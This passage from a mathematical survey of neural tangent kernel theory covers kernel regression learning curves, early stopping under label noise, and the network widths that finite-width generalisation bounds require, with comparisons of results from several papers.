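With a million weak directions, the predictor still reproduces every noisy label, but it does so using tiny components that almost cancel at any new input. The norm-based bound does not account for this cancellation. For $\sigma=0.5$ and a target of mean square 1, its leading term is about 1.4, while the formula predicts an excess squared error of 0.0005.

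The formula also predicts when training time affects the error. Simon and colleagues use ridge as a stand-in for early stopping, with training time $t=n/\delta$. For power-law spectra, $\nu$ is close to $1/t$ early in training, so the error depends on training time and hardly at all on the number of examples. Once $t$ passes $1/\nu_0$, where $\nu_0$ is the value of $\nu$ without a penalty, only more data changes the error. If the target lies along a direction with a small enough eigenvalue, the formula predicts that the first few examples raise the error above that of predicting zero, which an upper bound could not show.

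These are predictions, not guarantees, and they can err in either direction. They require the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients, whereas an upper bound computed from training labels requires neither. Simon and colleagues derive the formula by treating the values $\phi_i(x)$ as independent Gaussian variables, although all of them are functions of the same input. In one dimension this assumption can give a clearly wrong prediction. The kernel $\min(x,x')$ has eigenvalues that fall like $i^{-2}$, for which the formula gives $E_0=2$ and so an excess error of $\sigma^2$ from noise. But interpolation with this kernel joins neighbouring data points with straight lines. At a fraction $u$ of the way along a gap, the noise in the fit has variance $((1-u)^2+u^2)\sigma^2$, which averages to $\tfrac23\sigma^2$, so the prediction is 50% too high.

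Later work has partly closed this gap. *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression* (2024) bounds the formula's error at finite sample sizes, under conditions on the kernel's eigenfunctions. *A Comprehensive Analysis on the Learning Curve in Kernel Ridge Regression* (2024) justifies the Gaussian replacement when the ridge penalty is strong, so its result does not cover exact fitting.

Bordelon and colleagues and Simon and colleagues both found that the predictions agreed closely with results on MNIST, and Simon and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-10. In *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) approximate the kernel's eigenfunctions by Hermite polynomials, the orthogonal polynomials for Gaussian data, and obtain its eigenvalues from the covariance of the inputs instead of computing them numerically. With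 the target's coefficients estimated from labels, this method predicted learning curves on CIFAR-5m, on the house-number images of SVHN and on ImageNet. The approximations of the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions are less accurate on simpler data such as MNIST and tabular data, whose distributions are less Gaussian.

### Fitting noisy labels exactly

Whether a kernel predictor should be trained until it fits every label depends strongly on the dimension. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) reports in its review that, in one dimension, the interpolant of the two-layer ReLU NTK is approximately piecewise linear. By the calculation above, its excess error then stays at about $\tfrac23\sigma^2$ however much data there is. *Kernel interpolation generalizes poorly* (2023) proves that fitting noisy labels exactly gives poor generalisation in any fixed dimension for a broad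 family of kernels, including the NTK on spheres. Such problems require early stopping or a penalty.

In high dimensions, the kernel can have a regularising effect even without an explicit ridge penalty. Two random inputs are nearly perpendicular, so the higher powers of $x\cdot x'$ almost vanish between different inputs but still contribute to $K(x,x)$. They add a constant to the diagonal of the kernel matrix, as a ridge penalty does. *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2020) derives this for two-layer networks in the lazy regime and concludes that fitting the training data exactly can be optimal there.

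Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, found the exact boundary in one such setting. The inputs are uniform on a sphere and their number grows in proportion to the dimension. A fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is random and the rest are the sign of a linear function. Write the kernel as $k(u)$, with $u$ the cosine of the angle between two inputs. Training to the end gives the lowest test error along the run if

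$$\frac{k'(0)}{k(1)-k(0)-k'(0)}\;\le\;\left[\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1\right]^{-1},$$

and otherwise some finite stopping time is better. The left side compares the linear part of the kernel, which learns the rule, with the part that acts as a penalty. The number of examples does not affect the boundary.

For the two-layer ReLU kernel of Du and colleagues, $k'(0)=\tfrac14$ and $k(1)=\tfrac12$, so the left side equals 1. Fitting all the labels is then optimal if at most 11.4% of them are random. At a noise level of 3%, the norm-based bound is already worse than guessing.

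Stopping too late may raise test error only slightly, even above the threshold. For a kernel whose threshold is at 26% random labels, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová plot contours of the benefit of early stopping that range from 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points of test error. Where early stopping helps, a well-chosen ridge penalty helps slightly more, because the best weighting of the directions in this problem has exactly the form of a ridge filter. Gradient flow's advantage in the minimax analysis therefore depends on the target being very smooth, and does not carry over to every problem.

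## Carrying the kernel's guarantee over to a finite network

A rate for kernel gradient descent becomes a rate for a trained network once we can bound the distance between the two predictors. Excess risk is half a mean squared distance, and $(a+b)^2\le2a^2+2b^2$, so

$$R(f_T)-R(f_\rho)\;\le\;\|f_T-g_T\|^2+\|g_T-f_\rho\|^2.$$

The previous section bounded the kernel predictor's squared error, $\|g_T-f_\rho\|^2$. The bounds on the training trajectory enter only through the squared gap $\|f_T-g_T\|^2$.

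The transfer needs a bound on the gap between the two predictors that holds for all inputs at once under a single draw of the initial weights. A small gap on the training set, where both predictors eventually fit the same labels, is not enough because the norm averages over new inputs. Nitanda and Suzuki (2020) point out in *Optimal Rates for Averaged Stochastic Gradient Descent under Neural Tangent Kernel Regime* that a high-probability bound at each fixed input is not enough either. Even if the gap at any given input is below 0.01 with probability 99.9% over the initial weights, a particular network can have a gap of 10 on 0.1% of inputs, which alone adds 0.1 to the mean squared gap.

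The standard proof uses the kernel's smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_0$, to bound how far the weights move. But Nitanda and Suzuki note that the kernel's eigenvalues approach zero as the number of examples grows, so a guarantee that depends on $1/\lambda_0$ gets worse with more data. Early stopping ends training after a known time, which the proof can use to bound the movement instead.

### The gap for a deep network

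Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, carry this out for fully connected networks with $L$ hidden layers. They use the NTK scaling, fix the output weights, average the square loss over the examples, and take inputs of length one and labels between −1 and 1. The activation function and its first two derivatives must be bounded, as they are for tanh. (The paper also lists swish, a smooth relative of the ReLU, but swish is unbounded.) If the step size is at most $C^{-L}$ and the training time satisfies $1\le\eta T\le n/(C^L\log(n/\delta))$, then for a wide enough network, with high probability,

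$$\|f_T-g_T\|^2\;\lesssim\;\frac{C^L\,d\,(\eta T)^4\log^2m}{m},$$

where $d$ is the input dimension and $C$ depends only on the activation function.

The proof goes from the network to its first-order expansion at the trained weights, then to the linearised network trained separately, and finally to the kernel predictor.

Curvature separates the network from its expansion. For all inputs, and all weights within distance $R$ of the start, Zhou and colleagues prove

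$$\|\nabla^2f(x)\|\;\le\;C^L(R+1)\sqrt{\frac{\log(m/\delta)}{m}}.$$

Liu and colleagues had the same dependence on width for a fixed radius. Here the radius has to grow with training time, because without $\lambda_0$ nothing forces the weights to stop moving. Since the loss starts at ½ or less and never rises, the weights move by at most $\|\theta_k-\theta_0\|^2\le4\eta k$. The Hessian bound guarantees that the loss keeps falling, but only while the weights stay near their start, so Zhou and colleagues prove the limit on movement and the fall in loss together, by induction over the steps. With $R=2\sqrt{\eta T}$, the Taylor remainder is of order $R^3/\sqrt m$, and its square is of order $(\eta T)^3/m$.

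The expansion still differs from the linearised network because its weights come from the actual training run, which uses the gradients at $\theta_k$ rather than $\theta_0$. Each step adds an error of order $\eta(\eta T)^{3/2}/\sqrt m$ in the RKHS norm. Further training damps earlier errors, so the total is smaller than the $(\eta T)^{5/2}/\sqrt m$ obtained by adding up $T$ of them. Over further training time $t$, an error along a direction with eigenvalue $\mu$ shrinks like $e^{-\mu t}$, and it contributes $\sqrt\mu$ times its RKHS norm to the root-mean-square error. Since $\sqrt\mu\,e^{-\mu t}$ never exceeds $1/\sqrt t$, the total root-mean-square error is of order $(\eta T)^2/\sqrt m$.

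The proof also moves from the training set to new inputs in this step. The damping depends on the kernel's eigenvalues on the sample, while the root-mean-square error depends on its eigenvalues over the whole input distribution. The two sets of eigenvalues agree up to a constant factor, down to a size of about $1/(\eta T)$, provided $\eta T$ is below roughly $n/\log n$, which is why the theorem limits the training time.

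The remaining difference, between the linearised network and the kernel predictor, comes from the random initial kernel. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference between the finite network's initial kernel and its infinite-width limit over all pairs of inputs. Consider gradient descent with each kernel on the same data. The residual never grows, so each step adds at most about $\eta\Delta$ to the difference between their training predictions, which makes $\eta T\Delta$ after $T$ steps. At a new input, each step moves the prediction by $\eta$ times a kernel-weighted average of the residuals, and these now differ by up to $\eta T\Delta$. Summing again gives

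$$\sup_x|g^{(m)}_T(x)-g_T(x)|\;\lesssim\;(\eta T)^2\,\Delta,$$

with $g^{(m)}_T$ the predictor for the finite network's initial kernel. This stability result applies to any two bounded kernels and does not involve $\lambda_0$.

Zhou and colleagues prove the remaining bound, $\Delta\lesssim C^L\sqrt{d\log^2m/m}$. At a single pair of inputs the deviation would be of order $1/\sqrt m$. The factor $\sqrt d$ comes from covering all inputs, since a fine enough grid on the sphere has a number of points exponential in $d$, and the bound depends on the square root of that number's logarithm. Xu and Zhu had earlier proved uniform concentration for deep ReLU networks, but at a rate of only $m^{-1/6}$. At a width of $10^{12}$, $m^{-1/6}$ is 0.01 and $m^{-1/2}$ is one in a million.

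### Which kernel the network inherits

The theorem uses symmetric initialisation, which in a deep network has a side effect that Zhou and colleagues prove as a lemma. Any signal from a lower layer reaches the output through both neurons of each pair, whose opposite output weights cancel it. The gradient with respect to every lower layer is therefore zero at the start, and in the notation of the opening section the limiting kernel is

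$$K^\infty(x,x')=\Sigma^{(L-1)}(x,x')\,\dot\Sigma^{(L)}(x,x').$$

This is the kernel for training only the last hidden layer, on top of fixed random lower layers. The lower layers' weights do change in the finite network, but the theorem bounds the effect as an error. Subtracting the untrained network's output, instead of pairing neurons, would keep the lower layers' gradients. The kernel concentration result holds for each layer separately without the symmetry, so an extension to the full NTK seems feasible.

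The choice matters because $\beta$ and $\gamma$, the exponents for the target's smoothness and the kernel's richness, depend on the kernel. Nitanda and Suzuki illustrated this with two-layer swish networks, using targets built from the leading eigenfunctions of one layer's kernel. Test error fell quickly when they trained that layer or both layers, but much more slowly when they trained only the other layer.

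### The width that matches the kernel's rate

In the previous section, the kernel predictor's squared error was of order $(\eta T)^{-2\beta}+(\eta T)^\gamma/n$, with the best training time at $\eta T=n^{1/(2\beta+\gamma)}$. The network attains the same rate if its squared gap is no larger than $(\eta T)^{-2\beta}$. Ignoring $C^L$ and logarithms, this requires

$$\frac{d(\eta T)^4}{m}\le(\eta T)^{-2\beta},\qquad\text{that is}\qquad m\ge d\,(\eta T)^{2\beta+4}=d\,n^{\frac{2\beta+4}{2\beta+\gamma}}.$$

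With $\beta=\tfrac12$, $\gamma=1$ and $n=10{,}000$, the best training time is $\sqrt n=100$ and the kernel's rate is $n^{-1/2}=0.01$. The width must exceed $n^{2.5}=10^{10}$ multiplied by $d$ and the constants. The following table varies the training time and sets $d$ and all constants to 1.

| Training time $\eta T$ | Target not yet learned | Noise fitted | Width for a squared gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
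| 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 | $10^6$ |
| 30 | 0.03 | 0.003 | $8\times10^7$ |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | $10^{10}$ |
| 300 | 0.003 | 0.03 | $8\times10^{11}$ |

Up to a time of 100, longer training improves the kernel predictor, but each doubling of the time multiplies the required width by 16. After that, both the noise and the required width grow.

For a fixed width, the same trade-off limits how long the network can usefully train. At 10,000 neurons, the sum of the squared gap $(\eta T)^4/m$ and the unlearned part $1/(\eta T)$ reaches its minimum of 0.26 at a training time $\eta T$ of about 5. More data cannot lower this minimum, because neither term contains $n$. For comparison, predicting zero everywhere has an excess risk of at most 0.5, since the labels lie between −1 and 1.

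These figures leave out the constants, which can be large. The factor $C^L$ is the product of the most that each layer could stretch a signal. For tanh that is about 3.2 per layer, or 10 after squaring, so ten layers contribute at least a factor of $10^{10}$. The full risk bound also contains $\log^4(n/\delta)$, which comes from the kernel's own guarantee, not from the transfer. At $n=10{,}000$ this factor exceeds 7,000, which turns a risk of 0.01 into a bound above 70. Even with every other constant set to 1, the bound improves on predicting zero only beyond about a trillion examples. The theorem therefore establishes a rate of learning, but the bound's numerical value is uninformative for a realistic dataset. Zhu's explicit widths, which guarantee only convergence on the training set, had the same problem.

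Stochastic gradient descent, which uses one random example per step, needs more width. The squared gap grows to order $d(\eta T)^5/m$, plus a term $\eta\log T$ from the random choice of examples. Increasing the width does not remove that term, so the step size has to be small. In the worked case, the step size is about 0.01 and training takes 10,000 steps. This requires 10,000 single-example gradients, compared with a million for full gradient descent over 100 steps. However, the width must exceed $n^3=10^{12}$. A deep network a hundred times as wide has about 10,000 times as many weights, so at the widths in the theorems the stochastic method would need more computation overall.

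### Widths in earlier and related results

Nitanda and Suzuki were the first to obtain the minimax rate for a trained network. They analysed two-layer networks with smooth activations, trained by one pass of stochastic gradient descent with averaged weights and a penalty on the distance from the initial weights. They needed a width exponential in the number of examples $n$, and they say that reducing it was not their aim. Cao, Guo and Shi (2024) later reduced the required width to a polynomial in $n$ for $\gamma=1$ in *Generalization Analysis of Online Stochastic Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*.

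Nguyen and Mücke (2023), in *How many Neurons do we need?*, obtained far smaller exponents for full gradient descent on two-layer networks. Their error bound contains $B^3/\sqrt m$, where $B$ bounds how far the weights move. If the target lies in the RKHS ($\beta\ge\tfrac12$), early stopping keeps the norm of the fitted function bounded up to logarithmic factors, and this norm equals the distance the linearised network's weights move. They prove that $B$ grows only like $\log T$, whereas Zhou and colleagues allow $\sqrt{\eta T}$. Matching $1/\sqrt m$ to the kernel's error $T^{-\beta}$ then gives a required width of $T^{2\beta}$, or $\sqrt n$ in the worked case, which is comparable to the number of random features that kernel regression needs. For rougher targets, the weights move by up to $T^{1/2-\beta}$, and the required width rises to $T^{3-4\beta}$.

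| Result | Network and training | Width for the optimal rate | Worked case, before constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitanda and Suzuki | Two-layer, smooth; averaged stochastic | exponential in $n$ | more than $10^{4300}$ |
| Nguyen and Mücke | Two-layer, smooth; full gradient | $d^5n^{2\beta/(2\beta+\gamma)}$ if $\beta\ge\tfrac12$; $d^5n^{(3-4\beta)/(2\beta+\gamma)}$ otherwise | $10^2$ |
| Zhou and colleagues | Deep, smooth; full gradient | $C^Ld\,n^{(2\beta+4)/(2\beta+\gamma)}$ | $10^{10}$ |
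| Zhou and colleagues | Deep, smooth; stochastic | $C^Ld\,n^{(2\beta+5)/(2\beta+\gamma)}$ | $10^{12}$ |
| Zhou and colleagues | Deep, ReLU; either method | polynomial in $L$, $n$ and $d$ | at least $10^{30}$ |

The last column compares growth rates, not actual widths. At $T=100$, Nguyen and Mücke's limit on the movement, $160\log T$, is 737, while the limit in the deep-network proof, $2\sqrt{\eta T}$, is only 20. With $B=737$ in $B^3/\sqrt m$, a root-mean-square error of 0.1 requires about $10^{19}$ neurons, not a hundred. The logarithmic limit becomes smaller only once the training time exceeds a million, which corresponds to over a trillion examples.

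The ReLU figure follows from the slower concentration of the kernel in Zhou and colleagues' companion paper on ReLU networks. They bound the kernel's deviation by $m^{-1/6}\sqrt{dL}$, so it contributes $(\eta T)^4\,dL/m^{1/3}$ to the squared gap. Bringing this below 0.01 at $\eta T=100$ requires a width of $10^{30}$ times $(dL)^3$, but the dependence on depth is polynomial, whereas for smooth networks it is exponential. The rate $m^{-1/6}$ is probably not inherent to the ReLU. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (El Khoury, Vaiter and colleagues, 2026) gives a deviation of order $\sqrt{\log m/m}$ over a grid of inputs for two-layer ReLU networks.

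The deep-network proofs need more width partly because they use a different comparison. Nguyen and Mücke compare the network with the predictor for its own random initial kernel, then show that this kernel is about as rich as its infinite-width limit, with the same exponent $\gamma$. In a two-layer network, the random kernel is a sum of independent terms, one per neuron, so standard tools apply. In a deep network, the terms are not independent because each neuron's gradient depends on the weights of the other layers. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing directly with the infinite-width kernel, but their stability result then contributes $(\eta T)^4$ to the squared gap. A tighter bound on how far the weights move would not lower their width requirement unless the stability result also improved.

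A width that is polynomial in $n$ can still be enormous. Zhou and colleagues list a near-optimal result for linear combinations of deep networks that uses width $n^{cL(2p+d)^4}$, where $c$ is a constant and $p$ is the smoothness of the target. With $p=1$ and $d=10$, the exponent is $20{,}736\,cL$. These results all concern regression. For classification with a margin between the classes, widths polylogarithmic in $n$ can suffice.

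### Bilevel least squares

El Khoury and colleagues use the same transfer step within a bilevel optimisation problem, where an outer search adjusts a parameter $\omega$ and each evaluation of the outer objective requires solving an inner problem that depends on $\omega$. Instrumental variable regression, a method for estimating causal effects, has this form. When both levels are least-squares problems, the gradient in $\omega$ depends on two regression functions, which El Khoury and colleagues estimate with two-layer ReLU networks and early stopping. The two networks' squared errors appear directly in a bound on how close the outer search comes to a stationary point.

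The application requires a stronger transfer result than a single regression does. The inner network must be accurate for every $\omega$ at once, because the search reuses the same data at each step. The outer analysis also requires bounds on the average error, but the usual guarantees hold only with high probability and leave the error unbounded in the remaining cases. El Khoury and colleagues therefore set the network's output to zero in the rare cases, determined by the initial weights and the training inputs, where their guarantee may fail. Both networks then attain the minimax rate up to logarithmic factors at widths polynomial in their sample sizes. In experiments with 100 to 25,600 examples, the error of the outer search fell at about the predicted rates after they subtracted the part that does not depend on the sample size being varied.

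### No worse than the kernel, and no better

The transfer theorem shows that a sufficiently wide network performs at least nearly as well as its kernel predictor. The triangle inequality also gives a bound in the other direction:

$$\|g_T-f_\rho\|-\|f_T-g_T\|\;\le\;\|f_T-f_\rho\|\;\le\;\|g_T-f_\rho\|+\|f_T-g_T\|.$$

If the gap between the network and its kernel predictor is a tenth of the kernel's error, the network's error lies between 90% and 110% of the kernel's. The network can do substantially better than the kernel only if the gap is comparable to the kernel's error, and the theorem requires enough width to rule that out. Even with minimax optimality, another method may still do much better on a target with additional structure.

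Depth does not improve the rate in these guarantees either, at least for ReLU networks. Nguyen and Mücke cite a proof that the kernels of deep fully connected ReLU networks have the same eigenvalue decay as the kernels of two-layer ones, and so the same $\gamma$. They add that little is known for other activations, so the exponents for the smooth networks of Zhou and colleagues remain assumptions.

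Zhou and colleagues also directly measured the gap between trained networks and the kernel predictor. They used networks of width 64 to 512, inputs from a sphere in five dimensions, and a quadratic polynomial as the target. Wider networks had smaller gaps and test errors closer to the kernel's. The squared distance from the initial weights grew roughly linearly with time, as in the bound $4\eta k$. But the gap shrank after a short initial phase, while the theorem's bound grows as the fourth power of the training time. Both predictors were approaching the same target, which the bound cannot reflect because it only adds up errors.

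El Khoury and colleagues studied training outside the lazy regime by using the mean-field scaling and varying the size of the initial weights. The test losses at both levels were lowest when both networks started from small weights and could learn features. The losses rose as either network started from larger weights and its training became lazier.

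## Generalisation bounds that need less width

The theorems so far give sufficient widths without showing that narrower networks fail, so much of the width they require could come from the method of proof.

### The cost of sampling the kernel

The initialisation gap, between the linearised network and the kernel predictor, measures the cost of sampling the kernel with finitely many neurons. Montanari and Zhong calculated its effect on test error in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*. They consider two-layer networks with trained hidden weights, which makes $md$ parameters for $d$-dimensional inputs. The inputs are uniform on a sphere, $n$ and $d$ are both large, and $n$ is not close to $d^2$, $d^3$ or a higher whole power of $d$. Once $md$ exceeds $n$ by a logarithmic factor, the test errors of the linearised network and the kernel predictor differ by at most about

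$$\tau^2\sqrt{\frac{n}{md}},$$

up to logarithms, where $\tau^2$ is the mean square of the target plus the noise variance. The result covers exact fitting as well as ridge regression with any penalty.

Sampling needs this few neurons because each one has little influence on the kernel matrix. If the diagonal entries are of order one, each neuron adds a term of norm at most about $(n+d)/(md)$. In high dimensions the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix stays above a positive constant, so by Bernstein's inequality the sum of these terms fluctuates by about $\sqrt{(n+d)/(md)}$ relative to the kernel.

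Some of this width is unavoidable. With fewer parameters than examples, the linearised network has to satisfy $n$ equations with $md$ unknowns, so it cannot fit arbitrary labels. A nonlinear network needs almost as many parameters. Montanari and Zhong prove that a two-layer network with moderate weights needs $md$ to be at least about $n/\log d$ to fit clearly more than half of $n$ random binary labels with a fixed margin.

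For an actual network they adapt an earlier theorem that compares the fully trained network with its linearisation. The activation is smooth, the initial output is zero, and the output carries an extra factor $\alpha$ on top of the NTK scaling. The root-mean-square gap on new inputs is then at most a constant times

$$\frac1\alpha\sqrt{\frac{n^2}{md}}+\frac1{\alpha^2}\sqrt{\frac{n^5}{md^4}}.$$

At $\alpha=1$ the bound is small only if $m$ is well above both $n^2/d$ and $n^5/d^4$. (A remark in the paper understates the second figure by a factor of $d$.) With 10,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions and all constants set to 1, ten neurons provide as many parameters as examples, and 1,000 neurons bring the sampling term $\sqrt{n/(md)}$ down to 0.1. Bringing both nonlinearity terms down to 0.1 takes $10^{10}$ neurons. Far fewer are needed if the output is scaled up. At a width of 1,000, multiplying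 the output by 100 lowers the two terms to 0.1 and 0.03.

The proof therefore requires nearly all of this width to suppress nonlinearity, as in Zhu's explicit conditions. Montanari and Zhong think the condition at $\alpha=1$ is probably an artefact of the proof, so actual networks may need less width.

### Separating the classes instead of fitting the labels

Classification leaves more room than regression, because only the sign of the output has to be right. In 2019 Cao and Gu, in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks*, used this to replace the two-sided comparison with the kernel predictor by a one-sided one. They train a deep ReLU network with the cross-entropy loss and labels $\pm1$, using each of $n$ examples once. If the network is wide enough, the expected classification error of a randomly chosen iterate is at most

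$$\min_{v}\;\frac4n\sum_{i=1}^n\ln\left(1+e^{-y_if_{\mathrm{lin}}(x_i;\,\theta_0+v)}\right)+O\!\left(\frac{LR}{\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

where the minimum is over displacements $v$ of length at most $R$ in each layer. The network only has to do about as well as the best linearised predictor near the initial weights. It may end up somewhere else entirely.

The cross-entropy loss is convex in the output, and near initialisation the output is almost linear in the weights, so the loss is almost convex in the weights. For convex losses, a standard argument shows that the total loss during gradient descent is at most the total loss of any fixed choice of weights on the same examples, plus a term that depends on how far those weights are from the initial ones. Each example is new when training reaches it, so the accumulated loss also estimates the test error.

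Cao and Gu also put the bound in kernel form. It resembles Arora and colleagues' $\sqrt{y^\top (H^\infty)^{-1}y/n}$, but replaces $y$ with the vector $\tilde y$ that makes the bound smallest while satisfying $y_i\tilde y_i\ge1$ for every example. An example that the predictor classifies with a margin above 1 adds no constraint. Even with this looser requirement, the proof needs a width that grows like $n^7$, which is $10^{28}$ for 10,000 examples.

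Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, reduced it for two-layer ReLU networks by assuming a margin. In the infinite-width limit, suppose some displacement of the hidden weights changes the linearised output at every example by at least $\gamma_{\mathrm m}$ in the direction of its label. (The subscript stands for margin.) The displacement has total length at most one, and no neuron may take more than an equal share of it. Since only half of the neurons are active at any input, $\gamma_{\mathrm m}$ cannot exceed ½. For a target training loss $\varepsilon$, let

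$$s=\frac{4}{\gamma_{\mathrm m}}\left(\sqrt{2\ln(4n/\delta)}+\ln(4/\varepsilon)\right).$$

If $m\ge4096\,s^2/\gamma_{\mathrm m}^6$ and $\eta\le1$, then with probability at least $1-3\delta$ the training loss, averaged over the first $2s^2/(\eta\varepsilon)$ steps, is at most $\varepsilon$.

This width depends on the number of examples only through a logarithm. To fit $n$ outputs exactly, the weights move a distance $\sqrt{y^\top H_0^{-1}y}$, which can grow like $\sqrt n$. Separating the classes only requires satisfying inequalities, and moving the weights in one direction can satisfy them all. Moving a distance $s$ in that direction raises every correct output by $s\gamma_{\mathrm m}$. The loss on an example falls to $\varepsilon$ once the correct output reaches about $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, so a distance of order $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\gamma_{\mathrm m}$ is enough, plus an allowance for the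 random initial outputs. This argument does not use the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_0$.

Sampling accounts for little of the required width here too. At each example, the finite network's margin is an average of $m$ independent numbers between −1 and 1. With $\gamma_{\mathrm m}=0.1$, $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$, about 11,000 neurons keep all the margins above half their limiting value. The full condition, with $\varepsilon=0.1$, requires $5.6\times10^{14}$ neurons.

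Counting the neurons that may switch on or off, as in the earlier ReLU estimate, explains the difference. In the proof, each neuron can move by up to $\rho=4s/(\gamma_{\mathrm m}\sqrt m)$, so if their effects don't cancel, the switches change the output by up to $\sqrt m\,\rho^2=16s^2/(\gamma_{\mathrm m}^2\sqrt m)$. This change must stay below the gain $s\gamma_{\mathrm m}$, which requires $m>256\,s^2/\gamma_{\mathrm m}^6$, the same form as the theorem's condition.

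The limit on movement holds because the slope of the logistic loss is never larger than the loss itself. As the loss falls, the weights slow down at least as fast, so their total movement is bounded by a logarithm. Earlier proofs applied the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality here, which loosened the bound by a factor of $\sqrt T$.

Using a hundred times as many examples raises the required width by only 18%, but halving the margin multiplies it by at least 256. The margin can also shrink as the number of examples $n$ grows. Ji and Telgarsky show that with random labels, the margin is at most $1/\sqrt{20n}$ with probability 0.9, and the required width then grows at least as fast as $n^4$. Polylogarithmic width is therefore possible only when the kernel can separate the labels by a large enough margin.

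They also prove a lower bound, using a dataset called noisy 2-XOR with $d$-dimensional inputs. The label is 1 if the first two coordinates point along the first axis and −1 if they point along the second, while the other $d-2$ coordinates are random signs. The margin is at least $1/(60d)$. If $m\le\sqrt{d-2}/4$ and $d\ge20$, then with probability ½ the tangent features of the random network fail to separate even four of the points. Proofs that start from separable tangent features therefore need a width that depends on the margin, but this bound only forces the width to grow like $\gamma_{\mathrm m}^{-1/2}$, while the theorem requires $\gamma_{\mathrm m}^{-8}$. A narrower network might still learn the task by changing its features.

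The test error bound contains the term

$$\frac{16\left(\sqrt{2\ln(4n/\delta)}+\ln(4/\varepsilon)\right)}{\gamma_{\mathrm m}^2\sqrt n},$$

which is 147 in the example above, although a classification error never exceeds 1.

### Stability and near-convexity

Algorithmic stability measures how much the trained weights move when one example leaves the training set. If removing an example hardly matters, the network does about as well on it as on an example it has never seen, so test loss is close to training loss. Write $\theta_T^{(-i)}$ for the weights after training without example $i$, and $G$ for a limit on how fast the loss on one example changes with the weights. Then

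$$\mathbb E\left[\text{test loss}-\text{training loss}\right]\;\le\;2G\;\mathbb E\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left\|\theta_T-\theta_T^{(-i)}\right\|\right].$$

The two runs differ by one gradient term of order $\eta/n$ per step. How far they separate depends on whether later steps amplify these differences. A gradient step multiplies the difference between two nearby weight vectors by the matrix $I-\eta\nabla^2\ell$. On a convex loss with a small enough step size, this matrix does not stretch any vector. As with the nonlinear outputs discussed earlier, the Hessian of a loss $\ell(f)$ on one example is the sum of $\ell''(f)\,\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top$ and $\ell'(f)\,\nabla^2f$. The first term has no negative eigenvalues when $\ell$ is convex in the output. The second term's negative eigenvalues are at worst of order $-|\ell'|/\sqrt m$, by the Hessian bound behind linearisation. Each step therefore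 stretches distances by a factor of at most about $1+\eta|\ell'|/\sqrt m$. The argument uses the same curvature estimate as the transfer theorems, but it does not compare the trained network with its linearisation or with a kernel predictor.

Richards and Kuzborskij (2021), in *Stability & Generalisation of Gradient Descent for Shallow Neural Networks*, applied this to regression with two-layer networks and smooth activations. With $C$ a constant, their bound on the expected test loss is

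$$\left(1+C\,\frac{\eta T}{n}\left(1+\frac{\eta T}{n}\right)\right)\mathbb E\left[\min_\theta\left\{\ell_n(\theta)+O\!\left(\frac{\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2}{\eta T}\right)\right\}\right],$$

where $\ell_n$ is the average training loss. The minimum runs over actual networks, so the comparison is with the network that fits well and lies closest to the initial weights. Inserting the weights that the linearised network would reach recovers the bound of Arora and colleagues, so the new bound is at least as good, up to constants and logarithms. With noisy labels and early stopping, the test loss converges to the noise level, provided some network at a fixed distance from the start represents the target.

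Their proof avoids the kernel comparison but still needs a width of about $(\eta T)^5$ for regression. For 10,000 examples and a training time of 100, that is $10^{10}$ before constants, the same figure as in the transfer theorem for deep networks.

The logistic loss again does better. Taheri and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width*, exploit the inequality $|\ell'|\le\ell$, which makes the negative curvature shrink along with the loss. Over a whole run, the stretching factors multiply to at most about

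$$\exp\left(\frac{\eta\sum_t\ell_n(\theta_t)}{\sqrt m}\right).$$

The accumulated loss in the exponent is at most of order $s^2$, where $s$ is the distance to weights with small training loss. If the tangent features separate the classes with margin $\gamma_{\mathrm m}$, then $s$ is of order $\log T/\gamma_{\mathrm m}$, so a width of order $\log^4T/\gamma_{\mathrm m}^4$ keeps the product bounded. The curvature also matters at points between the two runs, where neither run directly controls the loss. Taheri and Thrampoulidis prove that if $\sqrt m$ is large compared with the squared distance between two weight vectors, the loss along the line joining them is at most a constant times the larger of its values at the endpoints.

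After about $n$ steps, the test loss is of order $1/(\gamma_{\mathrm m}^2n)$ up to logarithmic factors, compared with $1/(\gamma_{\mathrm m}^2\sqrt n)$ in Ji and Telgarsky's theorem. Training stops long before the kernel's eventual divergence under cross-entropy could matter. With a margin of 0.1, tanh neurons, inputs of length one, initial outputs of at most 1 and 10,000 steps, the stated constants give a width of $4\times10^{11}$. With 10,000 examples, the bound on the gap between test and training loss is 30. With a million examples and a million steps, it is 0.6, slightly below the loss of 0.69 from always predicting even odds.

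### Deep networks with a margin

In a deep network the Hessian bound worsens as the weights move away from their start, and the proof has to keep both runs close to it. Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar (2025), in *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods*, do this for smooth activations. If weights with small training loss exist at distance $s$ from the start, and $m\ge4\beta_L^2(6s)^{6L+4}$ with $\beta_L$ depending only on depth, then the expected difference between test and training loss is at most

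$$\frac{2.2}{n}\,\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\ell_n(\theta_t)\right].$$

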